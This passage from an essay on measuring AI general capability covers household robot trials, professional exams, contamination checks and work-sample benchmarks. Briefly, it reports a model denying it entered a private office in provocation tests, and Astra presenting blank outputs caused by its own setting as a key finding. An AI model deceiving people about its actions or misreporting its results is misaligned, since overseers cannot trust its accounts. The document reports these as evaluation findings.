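Rivière and Denain rated six household tasks in February 2026. They placed cooking at the early research stage. Their cooking task requires a robot to make a bacon sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Robots had made a peanut butter sandwich and an omelette, but none had tried a whole pasta dish. Watering plants, cleaning a kitchen and taking out the trash were rated one category higher because robots had done parts of each task or done it badly. Only folding laundry and tidying a bedroom were rated "validated in lab", partly because Physical Intelligence had shown robots doing both in homes that were not in its training data.

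They concluded that the main obstacle is transfer, meaning success with new objects and in new rooms, and advised readers not to assume it unless a developer has explicitly shown it. Several developers have since tried to show it.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026) reports a model that recombines skills to do tasks absent from its training data, such as using an unfamiliar kitchen appliance. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the model also folded T-shirts with an industrial arm for which the company had no folding recordings. It succeeded 80% of the time, about the same as experienced human operators using that arm for the first time. The operators are a good baseline because they used the same hardware as the model and were equally new to it.

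Figure ran the most informative test in September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. It sent in humanoid robots running a model called Helix 2.5 to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) notes that only a complete task counted as a success. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技, gives the detailed rules. Tidying meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys, and a trial failed if a person stepped in even once for safety. Staff checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the recordings used to train the robots on these tasks.

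The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). Figure also tested a model with the same design and task recordings but without pre-training on Index, the company's large collection of data on human behaviour, and it succeeded in only 9%. This controlled comparison makes better hands or easier homes unlikely explanations for the gain. Similarly, when Physical Intelligence trained its 2025 model without recordings from many other homes, the robot's rate of following instructions outside its training conditions fell from 94% to 33%.

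The 420 trials contain less information than 420 trials in separate homes would, because there were 14 per home on average and trials in the same home probably tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials per home and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If ρ were 0.3, the 420 trials would be equivalent to about 86 independent ones, and the 95% range for the success rate would widen from 52–61% to 46–67%, which is still far above 9%.

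This test comes close to the "new kitchen" version of the sandwich test, but Figure chose the homes and ran the trials itself. The robots had also practised all three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. At a success rate of 56%, a robot would have less than one chance in ten thousand of reaching the pass mark of 27 kitchens out of 30.

Sunday Robotics reports much higher reliability on a single chore. In July 2026 it claimed that its wheeled robot, Memo, folds clothes in unfamiliar homes with a success rate above 99%, based on the company's own scoring. According to humanoid.guide, the test conditions included inside-out trousers, blackout curtains, baby clothes, size 8XL shirts and people knocking garments to the floor.

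*狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) describes a longer trial that followed in the autumn. Memo worked for several weeks in 20 homes from the company's waiting list, and did 121 folding jobs involving 1,860 garments. It ran without teleoperation for 99.8% of its working time.

That figure is a share of time, not of jobs. If each job lasted an hour, the remaining 0.2% would be about 15 minutes, enough for five three-minute interventions, so roughly one job in 24 would have needed a person. A badly folded shirt needs no intervention, so it would not affect the figure. For someone wondering whether Memo would work in their own home, the sample is 20 homes, not 1,860 garments. If Memo did well in all 20, the lower bound on its chance of doing well in the next home would be 86%.

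Robots can therefore do some chores outside rehearsed demonstrations, but only a short list of them. Neither Figure's test nor Sunday's trial involved preparing food. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. That finding predates both trials and covers different tasks, so it doesn't conflict with their results. A success rate for "household tasks" is hard to interpret without the list of tasks.

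### Language models in charge of a robot

In the hardest version of the sandwich test, the request is vague, so the robot must judge what the person wants. Several tests measure that judgement while requiring little dexterity.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a small wheeled robot with no arms. The model received camera images and a map, and chose simple actions such as driving to a point, taking a photo or sending a message. The job was to fetch butter for someone in an office. The study tested the whole job and five parts of it, including finding the delivered packages, guessing which bag held butter, noticing that the person had moved, and waiting until they had taken the butter. Each of six models tried each task five times. Three people who did not know the tasks or the building steered the same robot with the same tools.

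The people averaged 95%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, or 12 successes in 30 runs. Claude Opus 4.1 came second with 11, so a single run decided the order of the top two. The failures on social tasks are firmer evidence. One task required noticing that the person had moved and asking where they were. All three people managed it, but the models failed all 30 of their runs, five per model. Grok 4 announced a delivery and was back on its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter.

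After reading the logs, the researchers also put one good score down to luck. Opus 4.1 got 60% for planning a route in short stages, but the models kept aiming straight at walls and the robot happened to drift round the corner. All six models date from 2025 and have since been replaced by newer ones, so the 40% result does not show the limit of current models.

Anthropic's experiments with a robot dog illustrate how fast such results go out of date. In August 2025 the company split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program the dog to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude took about half as long as the other (Anthropic, 2025). Claude Opus 4.1 on its own got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

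*Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181. Opus 4.7 averaged under ten minutes over three trials. These tasks were mostly programming, such as reading the dog's sensors and detecting the ball. Opus 4.7 failed when the dog had to nudge the ball home by itself, as the human teams' programs had. A researcher with more robotics experience did get this to work, so the times show only that Opus 4.7 was faster than people new to robots.

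The way a model connects to a robot can matter as much as the model. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had language models move a simulated arm directly in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The models completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. They did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model that handled the movements, although in most cases that model did even better alone. These July results may already understate what language models can do. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's Astra has beaten the best vision-language-action models at handling objects.

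Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five newer Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood what was around them. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't estimate how often a household robot would do such things. The results do show that a model can respond correctly to a written situation and still act wrongly when it has to recognize that situation through a camera.

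## Professional examinations

Language models handle situations described in writing better than those they have to recognize through a robot's camera, and professional exams consist almost entirely of written situations. The exams also save the tester much of the work of a kitchen test, because an examining body has already written the questions, set a pass mark and marked thousands of people's answers.

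The public also knows that these exams are hard. According to *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), most American jurisdictions require at least seven years of higher education, including three at law school, before candidates can take the bar exam. Most candidates then spend weeks or months preparing, and about one in five still fails the first time.

### How a model sits an exam

Testers mostly use past exam papers, official practice questions or mock exams from coaching companies. They usually give the model plain text. For example, Martínez (2024) bought official bar questions as PDF files and converted them to text for *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. Plain text works for law, but a radiology exam without the scans would not test whether the model can interpret them.

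Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect takes the bar exam with the books open, because its training covered so much text, while people take it without books. Lawyers also get their knowledge from reading, so this difference matters little if AGI is defined only by performance. Web search is a bigger problem because the model may find the official answers, so the tester should switch it off or use unpublished questions.

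Essay answers, unlike multiple-choice ones, need a judge, and that judge is now often another model. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models mark 150 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. Each model received the question, the official answer, the candidate's answer and the grading rules that human examiners use. It placed the candidate's answer in one of eight tiers, chose a score within that tier and justified its choice by citing the relevant sections of the law.

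The tester also has to decide which people to compare the model with. In the best-known exam result for an AI system, changing the comparison group moved the model's rank from the top tenth to slightly below the middle.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use, has a maximum score of 400. Half of the score comes from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two practical tasks, in which candidates use a file of documents to draft, for example, a memo or a letter to a client.

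When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score of 298, around the top 10% of test takers. Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues, who had run the simulation, reported a score of 297, which Tech Brew (2024) describes as high enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam.

Martínez could not find out how OpenAI had calculated its top 10% figure. OpenAI's technical report cites official score distributions for other exams but not for this one, and the exam's organizers don't publish percentiles. According to a footnote in a draft of the Katz study, a chart from a recent exam would put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam, and its chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

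Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's percentile therefore falls as the comparison group gets stronger:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
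|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, mostly repeaters | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from the Illinois charts. For the other two, Martínez assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, and worked out its spread from the pass rate in New York:

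standard deviation = (pass mark − mean) ÷ z

Here *z* is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, with the observed share of failures below it. The published percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35, so GPT-4's score of 298 is 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, at the 62nd percentile. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark. The other 69% includes the 31% of all candidates (62 − 31) who scored at least 270 but below GPT-4, which puts GPT-4 at the 45th percentile of those at or above the pass mark (31 ÷ 69). The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is the value in its table for a score of 300.

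VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. The exact figures in the last two rows are uncertain because they depend on an assumed bell curve. But the drop from February to July comes directly from the Illinois charts, and OpenAI had called its percentiles conservative.

In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez recommends comparing GPT-4 with first-time candidates or, if the claim is about lawyers, with those who passed. For a claim about AGI, the right comparison group depends on the definition. GPT-4 easily beat the standard of a well-educated adult in 2023, because most such adults have never studied law and would fail the bar exam. If the definition requires a model to match experts, the last of the four rows is the fairest comparison.

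None of this affects whether GPT-4 passed, because 298 is well above 270. The marking of the essays is more of a worry. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly (75.6% correct, against 75.7% in the original study), but found that the essay marking had departed from official practice in several ways:

- The markers compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland instead of using the official marking guidelines. Maryland does not say what scores those samples received.
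- The markers were lawyers from the research team, with no reported training as bar examiners.
- Official examiners first mark a set of 30 essays without knowing who wrote them, to make sure they agree with one another. The study did not follow this procedure.

GPT-4's poor results on other exams that involve writing were another reason for doubt. In Advanced Placement English Literature, an exam for high-school students, GPT-4 placed between the 8th and 22nd percentiles.

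A marking error can make the percentile misleading without changing whether the candidate passes. If trained examiners had given the essays 120 points instead of 140, the total would have been 278, still a pass at the most common passing mark, but at about the 39th percentile of first-time candidates.

GPT-4's score also depended on the prompt. When asked only to answer the question, it got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right. When Martínez added instructions and several worked examples, it got 79.5%. This raised it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates on that half of the exam. Human candidates don't get the equivalent of a better prompt during the exam, though a coaching course beforehand may be similar.

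### Law, accounting and medicine since 2025

GPT-4 is now several generations old, but researchers still use bar questions to test newer models. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continuing the training of frontier models, includes 608 such questions among its tests. However, recent results from other countries reveal more about where models are strong and weak.

*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) tested models on Indian law exams. On the multiple-choice papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scorers of past years in every exam, by an average of 14 points on a postgraduate admission test and 25 on an exam for Delhi's higher judicial service. On three written papers from a qualifying exam for advocates, however, all five graders gave the human answers a higher total than Gemini's, by between 9 and 50 marks.

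The graders also disagreed with one another. Their marks for the human paper on practice and procedure ranged from 69 to 98, and three of the five preferred the model's paper on advocacy and ethics. With differences that large, using a single grader could produce almost any ranking. Replacing the graders with a model would make marking cheaper but not necessarily better. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal and argues against relying on models alone to mark written legal answers.

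In accounting, GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four professional exams in 2023, including the one for certified public accountants, after seeing ten worked examples. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence that models passed the profession's exams long ago. However, an average can hide poor results in individual subjects. In *Large Language Models Acing Chartered Accountancy* (2025), GPT-4o scored 87% on auditing and ethics but only 20% on taxation, both at the intermediate level of India's exam. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, but separate scores for each subject are still useful, because a firm that wants a model to prepare tax returns needs to know how well it handles taxation.

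Models seem to have made similar progress on medical exams. In December 2025, *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) listed the US Medical Licensing Examination among the tests on which models had already achieved impressive results.

### The financial analyst exams

Patel and colleagues studied the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, a qualification for investment professionals. The exams have three levels, which move from separate factual questions to case studies and then to written answers. In 2023, GPT-4 passed Level I and failed Level II in mock exams. By the end of 2025, all six newer models Patel and colleagues tested passed all three levels, on 980 mock questions.

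| Level | Format of each mock exam | Rule for a pass | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 180 separate multiple-choice questions | 70% overall and 60% in every topic | 97.6% (Gemini 3.0 Pro) |
| II | 88 multiple-choice questions on case studies | 60% overall and 50% in every topic | 94.3% (GPT-5) |
| III | 44 multiple-choice and 44 written questions | Average of 63% across the two parts | 86.4% on multiple choice (Gemini 2.5 Pro); 92.0% on written answers (Gemini 3.0 Pro) |

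These pass rules are researchers' estimates. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) explains that the CFA Institute does not disclose the percentage needed to pass, which may vary between exam papers. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) used a slightly stricter pass mark of 65% for Level III, which many models also met. The uncertainty hardly matters for the newest models in Patel and colleagues' study, because even GPT-5, the weakest of the six on Level III, averaged about 73%.

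The written scores should be read with more caution because another model, o4-mini, marked them. When Patel and colleagues asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to reason step by step, its written score rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while its multiple-choice scores fell slightly. They suspect that part of the gain came from o4-mini giving longer answers higher marks. Results for the same model can also differ widely between studies. GPT-4o scored 46.2% on the written part in an earlier study and 66.7% in this one, enough to turn a fail at Level III into a pass. Patel and colleagues attribute the change mainly to different mock papers and a newer version of the model.

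The best models had their highest error rates in ethics, where they got about 17–21% of the Level II questions wrong. This weakness matters in a job that involves managing other people's money. Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models surpass the expertise that entry-level to mid-level analysts need. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the models can answer the exam questions these analysts face.

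### An exam that settles a bet

Exam results can also show whether forecasts about AI were right. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan reported that ChatGPT had scored 31 out of 100 on his labor economics midterm, a D. Matthew Barnett, who researched AI trends at Epoch AI, bet him $500 that a machine would soon do much better.

Caplan's *AI Bet!* sets out the terms, which are more precise than those of most AGI tests. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI system of Barnett's choice. The system gets one attempt at each, and Barnett wins if it earns an A or A− on at least five. Caplan marks the exams on the scale he uses for students. If Barnett thinks an exam or its marking was unfair, he can appeal to another economist, who may replace that exam with an earlier one. The bet is cancelled if more than four exams are excluded.

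Requiring A's on five out of six exams makes a lucky win less likely. If a system has an 80% chance of an A on each exam, independently of the others, Barnett has about a 66% chance of winning. At 90% per exam, his chance is about 89%.

GPT-4 came out two months later. A reader gave it the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed, and Caplan gave its answers 73 out of 100. He reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that this would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He had expected no more than a C that year. He did not concede, because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. The calculation above gives him about the same chance if GPT-4 had roughly a 90% chance of an A on each exam.

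In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett gave GPT-4 the same exam separately and marked it more harshly, for a total of 66. One question asked for a supply-and-demand diagram, which GPT-4 could only describe in words. Caplan gave its answer 17 out of 20, while Barnett gave 8 to the answer from his own run. Both total scores earned an A, which started at 60.

The main flaw in the terms is that Caplan marks the exams with money at stake, and nothing requires him to mark without knowing which answers came from a machine. His questions also leave room for opinion. Some ask what Caplan himself thinks, and one reader complained that he had deducted marks from GPT-4 for disagreeing with his politics. The right of appeal helps, but mixing the machine's papers with students' papers and hiding the names would help more.

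### Detecting contamination

Caplan first attributed GPT-4's improvement to contamination, since he had published the questions and suggested answers on his blog and the model might have trained on them. Friends assured him that it had no new training data. He then gave it a midterm from a course he had never taught before, for which no earlier exams existed. Caplan reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class.

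Bar questions are harder to protect because candidates can buy past ones. *Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that testers must assume GPT-4 may have seen every earlier question and its answer. Katz and colleagues maintained there was no contamination, but *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) points out that nobody can verify this independently.

A tester without access to the training data can still look for signs of contamination in the model's answers. The most direct method is Caplan's, which uses an exam written after the model's training ended. The new exam may be harder than the old one, so the tester needs human scores for both. If people average 65% on both exams while the model falls from 90% to 75%, contamination is a likely cause. The tester also has to account for later rounds of training, because a model may continue learning after its advertised cut-off date.

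Rewording old questions is cheaper. Suppose a model has memorized a share *c* of the questions and always gets those right, and answers the rest correctly at a rate *a*. If rewording completely defeats its memory, its score on the reworded questions is *a*, and:

original score = c + (1 − c) × a

c = (original score − reworded score) ÷ (1 − reworded score)

If a model's score fell from 85% on the original questions to 75% on the reworded ones, that would suggest it had memorized 40% of the questions. With 200 questions in each version, the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so a 10-point fall is unlikely to be chance. With 50 questions it is about 8 points, and the same fall would be weak evidence of memorization. The estimate would also be wrong if the model recognized the reworded questions, or if rewording made them harder. A group of people should therefore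 take both versions to check whether they are equally difficult.

Altering exam questions can separate recall from reasoning more clearly. The mildest change is to shuffle the answer options, and a stronger one is to change a fact so that a different option becomes correct. Suppose a client sues five years after a breach of contract, under a law that allows six, so the correct answer is that the claim can go ahead. If the tester changes five years to seven, a model that has memorized the question may still give the old answer, while a model that applies the rule will change it.

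These checks detect memorized questions well but are poor at detecting heavy practice on similar ones. Hawkins notes that developers sometimes create custom training data to target a particular benchmark, and Krakauer adds that this feedback between test and candidate is absent from ordinary psychological testing. Exams for people are an exception, since coaching companies prepare candidates for a known format, though on a smaller scale because no student can practise on every published question.

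### What exams take for granted

Professional exams mostly test difficult knowledge and its application, because these separate good candidates from weak ones. A bar exam has no section on remembering what a client said last week or noticing that a contract is missing a page. Almost every law graduate can do these things, so testing them would waste time, but we can't assume that a machine can do them.

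Martínez similarly objects that the shared bar exam tests general legal principles that don't match the law of any particular state, and that lawyers do not answer multiple-choice questions for a living. This criticism applies less to the exam's practical tasks, which require the kinds of documents that lawyers write at work. On the half of the exam that includes these tasks, GPT-4 reached only the 15th percentile of those who passed.

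Exams also give the candidate a defined problem. Hawkins grades tasks by how much agency they require, meaning how much the system has to work out for itself. At the lowest level, the tester points to a specific problem and explains what the solution should include. At the highest, the tester names a general area and asks the system to find and solve the problems in it. Most exam questions are near the bottom of this scale.

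Professional exams rarely reward candidates for recognizing when they don't know enough to proceed. A lawyer who is unsure of a rule can look it up or ask a colleague, but on a multiple-choice exam a confident wrong answer usually scores no lower than a blank. Hawkins proposes an office simulation to test this ability. The system processes documents according to a job manual in which a few of the rules conflict. When it meets a conflict, it has to request more information or refer the matter to a manager.

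Accounting provides a rough check on whether these omissions matter. GPT-4 averaged 85% on the professional exams in 2023, yet in July 2026 the best of nine much newer models met only 56.4% of the marking criteria on Benchek and colleagues' simulated bookkeeping tasks. The two percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared exactly. But if passing the exams were enough to do routine bookkeeping, models with three more years of progress should make few mistakes. Mercor built the bookkeeping test with a financial software firm, and neither company is neutral.

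A professional licence usually depends on more than an exam. Law graduates have spent years in classrooms, and new doctors work under supervision before treating patients alone. Their teachers and senior colleagues can see carelessness or dishonesty that a written exam would not reveal. The exam is a final check on people who have already been screened in this way.

If most lawyers who pass the bar exam are competent, then a pass is evidence of competence in a law graduate, but it is weak evidence about a candidate who passed without legal training, because almost no such people exist. *Caveat Lector* similarly concludes that GPT-4 passing once gives limited insight into how it would handle real legal problems.

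Defenders of exams can answer that people need years of training partly because they learn slowly, and that a machine shouldn't have to repeat every step. That seems right for lectures but is less convincing for supervised practice, which also shows how someone behaves. A developer could put a model through a similar trial period, and the record of that trial would be better evidence than the exam.

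*The Benchmark Trap* notes that many benchmarks lack an agreed definition of what they measure. Licensing exams still have the advantage of at least having a stated purpose, which is to decide whether someone with the required education is fit to practise. Problems arise when testers use the score but ignore the education requirement.

### Models that pass unseen papers

Contamination no longer explains the results as a whole, though it was a strong objection in 2023. Caplan's new midterm was an early sign of this. In October 2026, researchers set a much harder test, giving AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes their estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day, and specialists in neighbouring fields considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and run calculations,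 reached the right answer 98% of the time, for less than $3 per problem on average. Although the problems did not come from a professional exam, this result makes it hard to argue that the best models can only repeat answers they have seen.

Fresh questions do not resolve the other objections. An unseen bar paper still gives candidates the relevant facts and the question, and examiners mark it against a prepared answer. The researchers chose the physics problems because they could verify the answers. A client's problem may have no agreed answer, and the lawyer may learn only years later whether the advice was good.

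Passing an exam has also become weaker evidence of general intelligence because so many systems now pass. Suppose that 98% of general systems would pass a fresh bar exam, along with 90% of the non-general systems that developers might plausibly enter. A pass would then multiply the odds that a system is general by only 1.09. A failure would divide them by five, since 10% of the non-general systems would fail but only 2% of the general ones. A tester can therefore use a fresh exam as a cheap first filter and run the expensive trials only on the systems that pass.

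## Tests based on paid work

A tester can give a work trial to an AI system that has passed its exams, much as an employer who doubts what a certificate proves can hire an applicant for a trial week. Work trials cost more than exams and are harder to mark, but they can include the parts of a job that exams leave out.

### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted by Foresight Institute. The test measures the share of jobs that machines can do acceptably, so it can record progress long before any system can do them all. MIRI considered the employment test more demanding than the robot college student test.

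A thousand specialist programs, each able to do only one job, could together score very well on a test that measures only the fraction of jobs done. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nilsson argued against this approach and called for a system that starts with a limited set of built-in abilities and can then learn, or be taught, any of thousands of jobs.

To test for this, a tester would choose the jobs after the developers hand over the system and record how much teaching each job takes. A bookkeeper who moves to the purchasing department might need three weeks beside a colleague. A machine that learns the job in the same three weeks would meet Nilsson's standard, but one that engineers first have to retrain on 50,000 old purchase orders probably would not, even if it ends up doing the job better.

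A test can't cover thousands of jobs, so its designers have to pick a few. The roboticist Rodney Brooks picked two as targets for AGI, a carer for elderly people and a planner of service logistics, and admitted that other jobs would have served as well. Picking two jobs makes the goal concrete, but once they are public, developers can tailor their systems to them.

### Ng's Turing-AGI test

In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a test in which the job is kept secret (Ng, 2026, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*). The candidate, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and software such as Zoom, roughly what a remote worker without a webcam would have. A judge designs several days of work and delivers all of it through the computer. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator,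 then have it take calls, and give feedback along the way. An AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

The most important part of this design is that the judge can invent any job. Developers tune their models to published benchmarks, at least indirectly, and any fixed set of questions covers only a small part of intelligence. A judge who can choose any task is much harder to prepare for. Turing's judges had this freedom too, but they were trying to tell a machine from a person. Ng recalls that in the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran the Turing test, imitating human typing errors helped machines fool the judges. Ng's version tests how well a machine does the job, so imitating those errors would not help.

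Ng's short proposal does not specify how many jobs or judges to use, and "as well as a skilled human" could mean as well as the average professional or as well as the particular one tested. Success in a single call-centre job would also be weak evidence of generality. A workable version might use twenty unrelated jobs with three professionals in each, and have supervisors rate the work without knowing who did it. Hiding the machine's identity would take some effort, because a reply that arrives in two seconds would reveal it.

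The test also excludes all jobs that require physical work. This fits Ng's view that the public takes AGI to mean a computer that can do most or all knowledge work.

### Samples of real work

The tests that researchers have actually run mostly use single pieces of work instead of whole jobs, which makes it possible to compare many models on the same material.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks drawn from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, across the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. A typical task includes reference files and requires the model to produce a document, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Graders from the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or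 tied in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied in about 71%.

A 71% win rate does not mean that the model can do 71% of the work in those occupations, because the tasks have already been separated from the rest of the job and explained. The win rate also counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one, a difference that would matter a great deal to an accountant's client. OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra at its launch. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that the released results therefore don't show how Astra performs across economically valuable work, which is what OpenAI's own definition of AGI is about.

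*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 paid projects collected from freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief and the work the freelancer delivered. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Nearly half of the failures were poor-quality work, and about a third were incomplete or malformed.

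Thirteen months later Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This is rapid progress on work that looked almost out of reach a year earlier. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra is much wider on these paid projects than on other tests. A client who gave Fable 5.2 a random project from the index would still, more likely than not, get something worse than the freelancer delivered. The index leaves out projects that need discussion with the client, so a freelancer's whole job is harder than the projects it includes.

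### Epoch's tests on its own staff's work

Epoch AI tested AI models on jobs it knew well. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October 2026 with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Each task had a rubric listing the points on which Epoch would judge an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

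Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is a fail, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier points. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models, and someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it.

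*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

The zero in Epoch's October results covers only the tasks that remained after Epoch removed a basic chart-making task before publication. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff had begun using the model for that work. The small number of tasks also leaves the success rate uncertain. If a model fails 11 tasks out of 11, the 95% upper bound on its success rate for similar tasks is still 24% (1 − 0.05^(1/11)).

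| Test | Who wrote the tasks | Who grades | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | Professionals in the same occupation, comparing blind | Work as good as a professional's, or better |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers and their clients, as real projects | Human evaluators | Work a client would accept as equal to the freelancer's |
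| Epoch's work test | Epoch, from its own staff's work | Epoch, by hand | Every point that Epoch expects of an employee |

Another test, ORGWorld, simulates nine-hour workdays in which duties change and models must follow the organization's rules. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. A simulation can test whether a model keeps track of its work over a whole day, which a task that asks for a single document cannot, but the simulated colleagues and customers behave only in ways the designers imagined.

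OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports results on two more work benchmarks, Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench. It groups Agents' Last Exam with tests of computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software. Nearly every desk job involves using software, but a model can fill in a form without error and still fail to question it when it should. Before counting either score towards a claim of AGI, a tester would want the same facts about its benchmark that the table gives for the other three.

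### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by their 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The model usually works several times faster than the expert, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works on its own for two hours.

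METR wrote or collected the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks the answers. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then gets six runs at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

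Here *t* is the expert's time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The horizon at any other reliability *q* follows from the same curve:

horizon at q = h × ((1 − q) ÷ q)^(1/k)

If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and *k* is 0.86, its 80% horizon is about 8 hours and its 99% horizon is about 11 minutes. Headlines could therefore accurately credit the same model with a week's work or a few minutes' work, depending on which success rate they use.

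The 40 hours in this example are close to the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, a model with the imagined curve would need about eight more months of progress to do at 80% reliability what it now does at 50%, and a little over two years to reach 99%.

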